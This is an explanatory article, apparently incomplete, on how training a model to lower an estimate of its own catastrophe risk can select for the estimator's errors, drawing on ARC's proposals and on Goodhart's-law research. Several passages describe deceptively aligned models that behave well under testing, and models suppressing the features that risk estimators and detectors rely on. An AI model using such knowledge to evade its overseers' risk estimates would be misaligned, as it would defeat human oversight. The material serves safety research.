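# Goodhart's law when a model is trained to lower an estimate of its own risk

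## What it means to train against a risk estimate

Training a model against a risk estimate means adjusting the model until a procedure that estimates how likely it is to do harm returns a small number. The training may make the model safer, or it may produce a model whose risk the procedure underestimates. Such a procedure is useful because ordinary testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a developer runs a language model on 10,000 test inputs and never sees it misbehave, and users then run it a billion times. If the model misbehaves once in 100,000 uses, those users will see about 10,000 failures. If it misbehaves once in a trillion uses, they will almost certainly see none. The clean test result is about equally likely in both cases, so the developer needs another way to estimate the risk.

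### The limits of sampling

If a model fails with probability p on each independently drawn input, the chance of seeing no failures in n inputs is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. The values below are for a test of 10,000 inputs.

| Failure rate per use | Chance of a clean test | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
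| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.999999% | 0.001 |

If a model passes a test of about 10,000 inputs without a failure, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is very unlikely. The result is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000, because a model with that failure rate would pass about nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer needs about 3/p inputs, where p is the failure rate. That is 300,000 inputs for a rate of 1 in 100,000 and three trillion for a rate of 1 in a trillion.

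Failures of this kind occur in real models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and used another model to judge the replies. With one reply per request, built from the most probable word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

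Heavy use is one reason to care about tiny probabilities. Hilton's main reason, given in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), is that the inputs a model receives in use differ from the test inputs, so a failure that almost never occurs in testing can become common afterwards. His example is a model that behaves well unless its input suggests that the year is 2032. Testers would have to forge convincing newspaper articles to trigger the failure, and if they couldn't, their tests would show no failure until 2032. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that hopes eventually to train models against an estimated probability of catastrophe.

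### The true risk and the estimate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task low probability estimation: estimating the probability of an event too rare to appear in the samples one can afford. Its statement needs a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x), and a distribution D from which the inputs come. It also needs a catastrophe detector C, a classifier that returns 1 if a given output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The true risk is then

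p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses an engineering assistant as its running example. Here x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C flags actions that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Chat models pick their words partly at random, but this changes little because, as Hilton points out, one can count the random draws as part of x.

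An estimator is any procedure that returns a guess at p, and the guess is the risk estimate q. The simplest estimator counts failures in a sample. Others can estimate risks below the sampling limit by using some further fact or assumption about the model.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply with probability one in a million originally and one in a hundred after the change counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* instead measures failure rates in interpolated versions of a model that fail often and extrapolates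 to the real model along a trend line, but cautions that the trend is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

ARC prefers to estimate risk from the structure of the network. Suppose C flags an action only when it is "too large" in 20 specific directions at once, and that for each direction someone has found an internal feature of M that makes the action too large in that direction and is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the estimated probability of a flagged action is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, and nobody has had to find a bad input to calculate it. The whole estimate depends on the assumption that the features are independent.

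Wu and Hilton tested several such methods on transformers of one to four layers. As a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, they used the model ranking a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. According to Hilton's talk, they found these by running about a billion samples, while each estimator was limited to the equivalent of about 100,000. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent. Plain sampling was among the worst.

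Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find faults in both leading methods for the same problem. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of exactly zero. The recombining method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because it treats parts as independent when they are not.

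### Two places where a low estimate can be wrong

Even if q is one in a trillion, the model may still be dangerous, because C may miss harmful outputs. The true risk p counts only what C flags, so if C detects nothing, even a perfect estimate of p will be low. By default, ARC pictures C as a weaker, trusted AI system that gets extra time, can question M about its proposal, and flags whatever it doesn't understand. Such a detector can be useful even if it misses most catastrophic actions. If it recognises one in a thousand, p is a thousand times too low, but it is still higher for a model that deliberately attempts catastrophes than for one that never does. The scheme fails if there are catastrophic actions that C has no chance of recognising and M can tell which they are. ARC says it doesn't yet know how to build a detector with the properties it needs, and it has focused on estimation first.

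Detectors also raise false alarms, which matter more as the events get rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, and each request got 10,000 replies, 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if every reply were harmless. The 74% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B therefore depends heavily on their judge having a lower false-alarm rate than that.

The other possibility is that C works and the estimator has miscalculated the probability of triggering it. The zeros that Parulekar and Liu describe are errors of this kind, as is a product of 20 small probabilities when the 20 features tend to switch on together. Fixing these errors requires improving the estimator, which won't remove a blind spot in C.

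### Reporting, choosing and training

How much an error in q matters depends on what the developer does with q. The mildest use is to compute it for a finished model and include it in a safety report or release decision. The error may be large, but nothing has pushed the model towards it. The developer still has to decide whether it is worse to underestimate risk, which misses real failures, or to overestimate it, which raises false alarms and wastes auditors' time. Parulekar and Liu show that this decision can change which estimator is best. When they penalised both mistakes about equally, their own method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, beat the recombining method on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombining method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

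A developer can also compute q for several finished models and keep the one with the lowest. Hilton describes this use in his talk, as a way to select models that don't cause the catastrophe. This is a sensible aim because crude tests can rank models wrongly. Angell and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. However, choosing the lowest q favours models whose risk the estimator understates as well as models that are safer, so the chosen model may not be the safest.

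Finally, the developer can follow the gradient of q during training. This means computing how q changes with a small change in each of the model's weights, moving all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers q, and repeating this many thousands of times. A plain count of failures doesn't work for this, because if the sample contains no failures, the count stays at zero under small changes to the weights and gives no direction to follow. Gradient training needs an estimator that varies smoothly with the weights and returns something above zero for failures nobody has seen, and this is the kind of estimator that relies most on assumptions. The training procedure does not distinguish a step that lowers q by making the model safer from one that lowers q by making one of those assumptions false.

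### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the British case in *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his later account, describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure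 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains when the collapse happens or how bad it gets, and a developer using a risk estimate needs to know both.

### Two things called adversarial

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for both inputs and models, and the two uses are easy to confuse. An estimator that is accurate on ordinary models and inputs can still fail on adversarial inputs or adversarial models.

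An adversarial input distribution is a D that someone has searched for to make a fixed model behave as badly as possible. ARC suggests treating a red team (testers whose job is to provoke bad behaviour) in this way. The team's process for writing inputs has some probability of producing a catastrophic one, even if it never has so far, and one can try to estimate that probability. For the model that waits for 2032, Hilton proposes randomising details that are hard to forge, such as the name of the president, in the hope that some combination in the distribution would have been convincing. The questioners at his talk were not entirely satisfied, and he agreed that someone still has to think of plausible situations, as in any adversarial testing.

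An estimator that learned from ordinary data can fail on inputs like these. ARC's example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a network's recurring internal features from samples of its activity. If none of the samples come from catastrophic inputs, the tool may never learn the features that matter on those inputs. Angell and colleagues found that rewording requests, even with no intention of tricking the model, sometimes shifted the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

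The other adversary is training itself. Pushing q down selects models because they score well, and an estimator that is right about typical models may be wrong about these. ARC gives an example based on a logic problem. Suppose M acts catastrophically exactly when its input, a row of on/off switches, meets every condition on a list. Each condition holds if at least one of three specified switches is in its specified position, so it holds with probability 7/8 when the switches are set at random. A simple estimator treats the conditions as independent and returns (7/8)^k for a list of k conditions. This estimate is exactly right on average for lists drawn at random, but ARC warns that it can be very bad for a list that a training process selected.

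A variation on ARC's example shows how large the error can be. A random list of 20 conditions has an estimate of about 7%, and its true risk is also about 7% on average. For a list of 200 conditions, all of which hold whenever switch 1 is on, the estimate is (7/8)^200, between two and three in a trillion, but the true risk is just over one half. Training on q alone would favor the longer list because its estimate is lower by a factor of more than ten billion, even though its true risk is about seven times higher.

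Wu and Hilton tested accuracy only on ordinary models. They picked their rare tokens at random, so the transformers had not been trained to make those tokens look improbable to an estimator. A developer who trained against q could well face both problems together. In one sketch, ARC proposes choosing, from a family of bell-shaped input distributions, the one that maximises the estimated probability of catastrophe, and then training M to minimise that estimate. The estimator would then have to be right about inputs and models that had both been chosen for their effect on its output.

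## Why minimising an estimate selects its errors

The relation between the true risk p, the risk estimate q and the estimation error e is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale:

ln q = ln p + e.

The error e is zero when the estimate is right and negative when it is too low. An estimate ten times too low has e = −2.3, whether the true risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

Suppose training lowers q from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, so that ln q falls by 4.6. The developer would see the same q whether the true risk had also fallen by a factor of 100, had stayed the same while e fell by 4.6, or had risen tenfold while e fell by 6.9.

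The gradient splits in the same way: ∇ln q = ∇ln p + ∇e. A training step moves the weights a short distance against this sum. If ∇ln p and ∇e are at right angles, the step lowers the true risk and the error, each in proportion to the square of its gradient's length. An error gradient three times as long as the risk gradient then accounts for nine tenths of the fall in ln q. If the two gradients partly oppose each other, a step can raise the true risk, which happens whenever the angle between ∇ln q and ∇ln p is more than 90 degrees.

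Training is affected only by how the estimator's error varies among the models that training can reach, so a constant error does no harm. If an estimator returns a thousandth of the true risk for every model, ∇e is zero and training on q works as well as training on p, although q would still understate the risk in a safety report. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about a learned reward that is off by a constant, since adding a constant leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

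### The optimiser's curse

The simplest case, which needs no gradients, is choosing the finished model with the lowest q. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this kind of choice in decision analysis, where a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate.

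*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also applies to risk. Let A be the model with the lowest estimate and B the model with the lowest true risk. A's estimate is no higher than B's, and A's true risk is no lower than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true risk) can't be higher than B's. If the errors average zero for each model, B's error averages zero, because the estimates don't affect which model is B. A's error must therefore average zero or less.

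The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates. If they all have the same true risk and the errors are independent and normal, the chosen model's expected error is 0.85 standard deviations below zero with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the size of this error in standard deviations as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4 for n candidates, up to 100 million.

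Suppose every model in a set has a true risk of 1 in a million, and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. About two thirds of the estimates are then within a factor of about three of the truth, which would be good for probabilities this small. The table gives the expected lowest estimate, averaged on the log scale.

| Candidates | Standard deviations below the truth | Lowest estimate | Times too low |
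|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 in 10 million | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.4 in 100 million | 42 |
| 1 million | 4.87 | 3.7 in a billion | 270 |
| 100 million | 5.69 | 1.4 in a billion | 700 |

With a thousand candidates, a developer who trusts q expects 24 failures in a billion uses but gets about 1,000. The chosen model is no more dangerous than the rest, so the search has produced only false confidence. The size of the error also depends on luck. Grossmann calculates that the largest of 1,000 standard normal values lies between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases, which here makes the estimate between 22 and 106 times too low.

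Positive correlation between the errors weakens the curse. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good alternatives, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the bias disappears. Snapshots of one model taken a few training steps apart probably share most of their errors, so choosing among a thousand of them creates much less bias than choosing among a thousand unrelated models.

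### How much of the improvement is real

Real differences between candidates also weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and later corrected the results (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When the gap between neighbouring values equals the standard deviation of the errors, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 they originally published.

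*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for choosing the candidate with the best measured value. The winner measures better than the average candidate, and the fraction of that lead that is real is, on average, the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the true and error variances. If true risk varies as much as the error does, half of the apparent improvement is real on average.

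Suppose the true risks of 1,000 models centre on 1 in a million with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, and the errors in their estimates have the same spread. The lowest estimate will be around 5 in a billion, about 200 times below the centre. Because the two spreads are equal, only about half of that improvement is real on a log scale, which corresponds to the square root of 200. The chosen model's true risk will therefore be around 7 in 100 million, 14 times below the centre. Choosing by the estimate was well worth doing, but the estimate still understates the chosen model's risk by a factor of 14.

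The same paper considers a rule that accepts any change that seems to help. A change that makes a model worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the accepted change looks about half a standard deviation better on average even though it is one standard deviation worse.

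Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution for the true values that the analyst chooses before seeing the estimates. For the thousand models above, this halves each estimate's distance from the centre on the log scale, so the winning estimate of 5 in a billion becomes 7 in 100 million. The same model is still chosen because all the estimates were equally noisy. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice. Suppose an estimator with errors of a full power of ten puts one model's risk at 1 in 10 million, and an estimator with errors of a quarter of a power of ten puts another's at 2 in 10 million. With the same prior, the corrected figures are about 6 and 3 in 10 million, so the second model is the better choice.

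Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of this remedy, asked where the prior is supposed to come from. This is hard to answer for rare failures. The developer needs to know how widely true risks vary among the candidates and how large the estimator's errors are for those candidates, but can't measure either directly if the risks are too small to sample.

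Another remedy is to estimate the winner's risk again with fresh data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that this removes the part of the curse that comes from random noise, but not any bias in the predictive model used to make the estimates. A risk estimator that draws samples has some random noise that fresh samples can remove. An estimator that multiplies feature probabilities as if they were independent makes the same error on the same model every time, so running it again doesn't reveal the error. Training can also exploit repeated errors like this the most, because noise that changes from step to step tends to average out.

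### Four ways for the relationship to fail

Gradient training moves through a continuum of related models rather than picking from a fixed list, and it can end up far from any model on which someone has checked the estimator. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart, as they call it, is the optimiser's curse. The measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. The thousand models with identical risks are an example. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, instead calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it.

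In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the relationship the estimate relies on no longer holds. Suppose a developer studies models that fail between once in 100 and once in 10,000 uses, and finds that the failure rate falls tenfold for each unit reduction in some internal feature. A separate mechanism causes one failure in 100,000 uses regardless of the feature's value. It adds at most a tenth to the failure rate of the models studied, so the developer misses it. Training then suppresses the feature until the estimate is 1 in 10 billion. The true risk is about 1 in 100,000, so the estimate is 100,000 times too low.

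A measure can fail like this even if it looked good on the model's usual behaviour. In a numerical example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At the start, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88. A little optimisation raises average acceptability above its starting value of 0.74, mostly by replacing output 2 with output 1. Complete optimisation makes the model give output 3 every time, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

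Causal Goodhart arises when the developer changes the measure without changing what used to make it informative. Replies that open with an apology are rarely harmful, because models tend to apologise when they are about to refuse. An estimator could learn to give such replies a low probability of harm. Training a model to lower that estimate might then produce one that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example with answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be both long and good.

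Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. A model that had its own goals and knew how the estimator worked could, during the assessment, suppress the features that the estimator relies on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not extend to models capable of them. The other agent can also be a person. If a company pays its engineers for low risk estimates, they have a reason to choose designs whose risk the estimator underestimates.

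*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because the monetary relationships Goodhart described broke down, while in the regressional case the relationship between q and p doesn't change. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who tests an estimator on ordinary models learns about its regressional errors but may learn nothing about the other kinds.

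### Heavy-tailed errors

In the table of candidates, making the search a thousand times larger makes the estimate only about six and a half times worse. The growth is this slow because the errors are normally distributed, so extreme errors are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome can be much worse when extreme errors are more common.

Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to write replies that a learned reward model scores highly. The score U of a reply is its true value V plus an error X. Developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. If the trained model always gives an output that originally had a one-in-a-million probability, the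 divergence is 13.8 nats. Developers hope that the reward model is accurate near the starting point and that the penalty keeps the trained model there.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Suppose the scores of the starting model's replies are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. The theorem is that for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the starting model, there is a model within that limit whose average score exceeds the target. If true value is light-tailed, a small enough limit also keeps its average close to where it started. The average score can therefore be arbitrarily high with almost no gain in true value. This part of the argument doesn't require X and V to be independent.

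The proof works by making very high-scoring replies slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x², and the aim is to raise the average score by at least 10. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100 achieves this with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also achieves it, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. A heavier penalty on divergence doesn't help, because moving further out in the tail always reduces the divergence needed. If the chance of a score above x is e^(−x) instead, raising the same scores to the same probabilities takes about 10 nats in each case, and the penalty works as intended.

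Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these models. They think it more likely that ordinary penalised training will increase both the score and the divergence, possibly with a gain in true value. They also checked two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. A direct search for high-scoring text didn't find a way to raise the score substantially with little divergence. Using the best sequence it found 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point.

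A reward model scores single replies, while a risk estimate describes a whole model, so the KL theorem doesn't carry over directly to training against q. Another of their results fits better. Here V is −ln p, X is −e, and we keep only models whose −ln q exceeds a threshold. If X and V are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as the threshold rises, the average ln p of the models kept returns to the average for all models, so a higher threshold eventually selects only for error. If X instead has a tail thinner than any exponential and there is no limit to how safe a model can be, raising the threshold keeps selecting safer models.

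Some risk estimators seem capable of enormous errors. In ARC's example of 20 features, the estimate is 10^−40, but the true risk is 10^−2 if the features always switch on together. Parulekar and Liu describe importance sampling estimates of exactly zero, which have infinite error on the log scale. Training on the estimate q instead of ln q caps the reward for such errors, since q can't go below zero. However, a model with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and an estimate of 10^−40 still gets an almost perfect score.

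Even when errors are light-tailed, selecting for extreme estimates may not improve the true value if the errors depend on it. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value V is normal, and the error X is normal noise when V is within one standard deviation of its mean and zero otherwise. The estimate is unbiased at every value of V, but the most extreme scores all come from the middle group, so selecting for them does not improve V on average. A risk estimator that was exact for very safe and very dangerous models, and noisy for the rest, would likewise give its lowest estimates to models of middling risk. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

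Later work has extended the theory. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect with normal errors, but shows that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent and gives a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimisation occurs.

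### When to stop

A developer who can't correct an estimator's errors could still limit how strongly training selects for them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. But however few the bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. To use this result, a developer would have to know how much to limit those capabilities.

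In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping point for agents in environments with a finite number of states and actions. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and a reward function amounts to a direction in which to move through it.

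Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face. Suppose the true reward points north and the proxy points 60 degrees east of north. Each metre in the proxy's direction then moves the policy half a metre north. Now suppose the policy meets a face, like a wall, that runs 30 degrees south of east. Each metre along the wall still moves the policy half a metre in the proxy's direction, but also half a metre south, so the true reward starts to fall even though neither reward function has changed.

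Suppose the developer knows only that the true direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it could be up to φ + θ from the true direction, and the true reward can fall once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. Progress on the proxy per metre travelled is cos φ, so the developer should stop training when it drops below sin θ. In the example, sin θ is 0.87. Progress is 1 before the wall and 0.5 along it, so training stops at the wall. On a path of steepest ascent, progress per metre never rises, so the developer gains nothing by waiting for it to recover.

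Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and randomly generated ones. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With a correct θ, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule loses this reward because it guards against every possible true reward within θ of the proxy, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising.

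The rule would be hard to apply to a risk estimate. If the developer's θ is too small, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as that of unrestricted training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. A developer can similarly measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by counting failures, but not a rate of 1 in a trillion. The true risk also isn't a linear function of a network's weights, so the angle between ∇ln q and ∇ln p can start small and grow during training.

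### Errors on one side only

All of these problems arise only if e can be negative. Suppose an estimator never returns a number below the true risk, for any model that training could produce. Then e is never negative, and a model with q at 1 in a billion has a true risk of at most 1 in a billion, however hard the developer searched for it. Minimising q still selects for low e, but this now means favouring models whose risk the estimator overestimates least, which does no harm to safety.

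An estimator that overestimates risk only on average gives no such protection. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 for safety doesn't help during training either, because it adds a constant to e, leaves the gradient of ln q unchanged and so leads to the same model. The margin helps only when the developer reads the final estimate, and only if no model that training could reach has an estimate more than 1,000 times too low. A margin of 1,000 would usually be enough for the table of candidates, but the 20 features that switch on together would need a margin of 10^38.

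A useful sound upper bound, meaning an estimate proved never to be below the true value, may be unobtainable. An estimator that always returns 1 is sound, but training can't lower it. There may be bounds that training can lower, but only for models simple enough to analyse, which may not be the ones a developer wants to use. Proved bounds exist for some image classifiers.

For estimators that can err in both directions, the theory doesn't determine how large the errors are, and testing on ordinary models may not reveal it either. Suppose an estimator is wildly wrong on one model in 10,000. A developer who checks it on 1,000 models has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, while a search over a million models will come across about 100 models that the estimator gets wildly wrong. Testing a model on a sample of inputs can miss its rare failures for the same reason.

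The damage from an estimator's error also depends on whether training can reach the models where it occurs. A huge error does no damage if no sequence of small improvements in q leads to it, but an error need not be the largest to do damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses gradient training on imperfect rewards and finds that a bad output can make training stall near it if its reward is above the current average but below that of the best output. A risk estimator might similarly hold training near a dangerous model that it rates as slightly better than average.

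*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how much reward gain a given number of human comparisons can support, regardless of the estimator built from them. For risk, the corresponding question is how far a developer can lower q before the evidence behind the estimator no longer supports the result. The answer depends on the estimator and the training method, and to find it a developer has to train against the estimator and then measure the true risk in some other way.

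## ARC's proposal to train against an estimated probability of catastrophe

ARC's plan builds on adversarial training, a standard way to remove rare failures. A red team or a search program looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model on them until it behaves well. This can only remove failures that the search finds. ARC proposes to search for distributions of inputs instead, using an estimator that can return a small positive probability of catastrophe even if nobody has found a catastrophic input. The developer would then train the model to lower that probability.

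### The scheme

The basic version, in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), has three steps:

1. Build a catastrophe detector C. ARC's example is a group of GPT-5 instances that work together and investigate carefully whether the model is doing anything suspicious.
2. Adjust the input distribution D to raise the expected value of C(M(x)). Because C returns 1 or 0, this expected value is the true risk p on D.
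3. At the same time, train M to lower the same expected value.

Steps 2 and 3 work against each other. Suppose an engineering assistant has a risk of 1 in 10 million on projects about power grids and 1 in a billion on projects about chemistry. The search moves D towards power grids, and training lowers the risk there to 1 in a trillion. Chemistry is now the riskiest area, so the search moves D there, and training lowers that risk too. The process ends when the search can't find a distribution on which the risk is above some target. D can be as complicated as the distribution of another language model's outputs, with the developer training that model to write inputs that raise the expected value.

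ARC wants M to be safe before anyone uses it, because C may be too slow to check every output and because blocking an output can be dangerous. ARC's tail-risk post gives the example of a high-stakes situation with no safe alternative action.

ARC names two main weaknesses in the scheme. If M is more capable than C, it may find catastrophic outputs that C passes as harmless. Even with a perfect C, sampling can't measure the expected value when catastrophes are rare. Step 2 then can't distinguish a distribution with a risk of 1 in a billion from one with twice that risk, and step 3 has no gradient to follow. An estimator that responded to such small differences would make both steps possible.

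An estimate that was wrong by a factor of 100 might still distinguish a deceptively aligned model from a benign one. Deceptively aligned models, which especially worry ARC, behave well in training so that they can cause harm later. Such a model has to judge whether a situation is a test, and it will occasionally be wrong. If it mistakes one test in a billion for a real opportunity to cause harm, its risk on D is about 1 in a billion. ARC expects a benign model's risk to be much lower, because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident.

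### Two families of estimator

Wu and Hilton used a rare output token (the target) as a stand-in for catastrophe and compared two families of estimator. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and in their experiments it always output the highest-scoring token.

The first family is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered the model to make failures common, whereas Wu and Hilton altered the inputs. They drew inputs x from a new distribution that favours the target token, and used the identity

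p = E[(probability of x under D ÷ probability of x under the new distribution) × 1 if M(x) is the target, else 0],

where the average is over the new distribution.

Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. The simpler method treats each position in the input separately, so it can't represent a target that scores highly only when the last two input tokens match. It uses gradients to find which tokens tend to raise the target's score at each position, makes those tokens more likely, and repeats. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score. They adapted it from a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

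Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target. If they find none, they return zero.

The second family, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. The main example is Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the recombining method that Parulekar and Liu later criticised.

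Just before these transformers score the tokens, they represent the input as a list of 512 numbers, called an activation. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the activation into a part a, which lies along one chosen direction, and a remainder b. Running the model on n inputs gives n values of a and n values of b. If a and b are independent, any a could have occurred with any b, so the method pairs each a with each b to get n² synthetic activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would make the target the highest-scoring token. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion pairs, but the method doesn't have to check them one by one. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the method can sort the values of a and count how many lie in it.

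Wu and Hilton first rescaled the activations so that a and b would be uncorrelated, then chose the direction by finding the shortest move from the average activation that makes the model output the target. The rescaling doesn't guarantee that a and b are independent. For example, if a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and b is always a², their correlation is zero even though a determines b.

The method also works best when a and b contribute about equally to the output. In Wu and Hilton's example, a and b are independent normal variables and the event has a probability of 1 in a billion. The method needs about 32,000 samples if the two contribute equally, and about 100,000 if b counts twice as much as a. If only one of them matters, it needs about a billion, the same as plain sampling.

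### How well the estimators worked

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. The distributions included strings of hexadecimal digits, English words, Spanish text, fragments of Python code and capital letters representing someone screaming. In each distribution, the tokens were independent of one another. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four distributions, then tested them without further changes on the other four and got similar results.

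To find the true probabilities, ARC ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. It then picked 256 tokens at random from those with a true probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. In two cases there were fewer than 256, so it used them all. Each estimator had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With this budget, plain sampling has only a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million token at least once. The measured probabilities are also imprecise at the bottom of the range, because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

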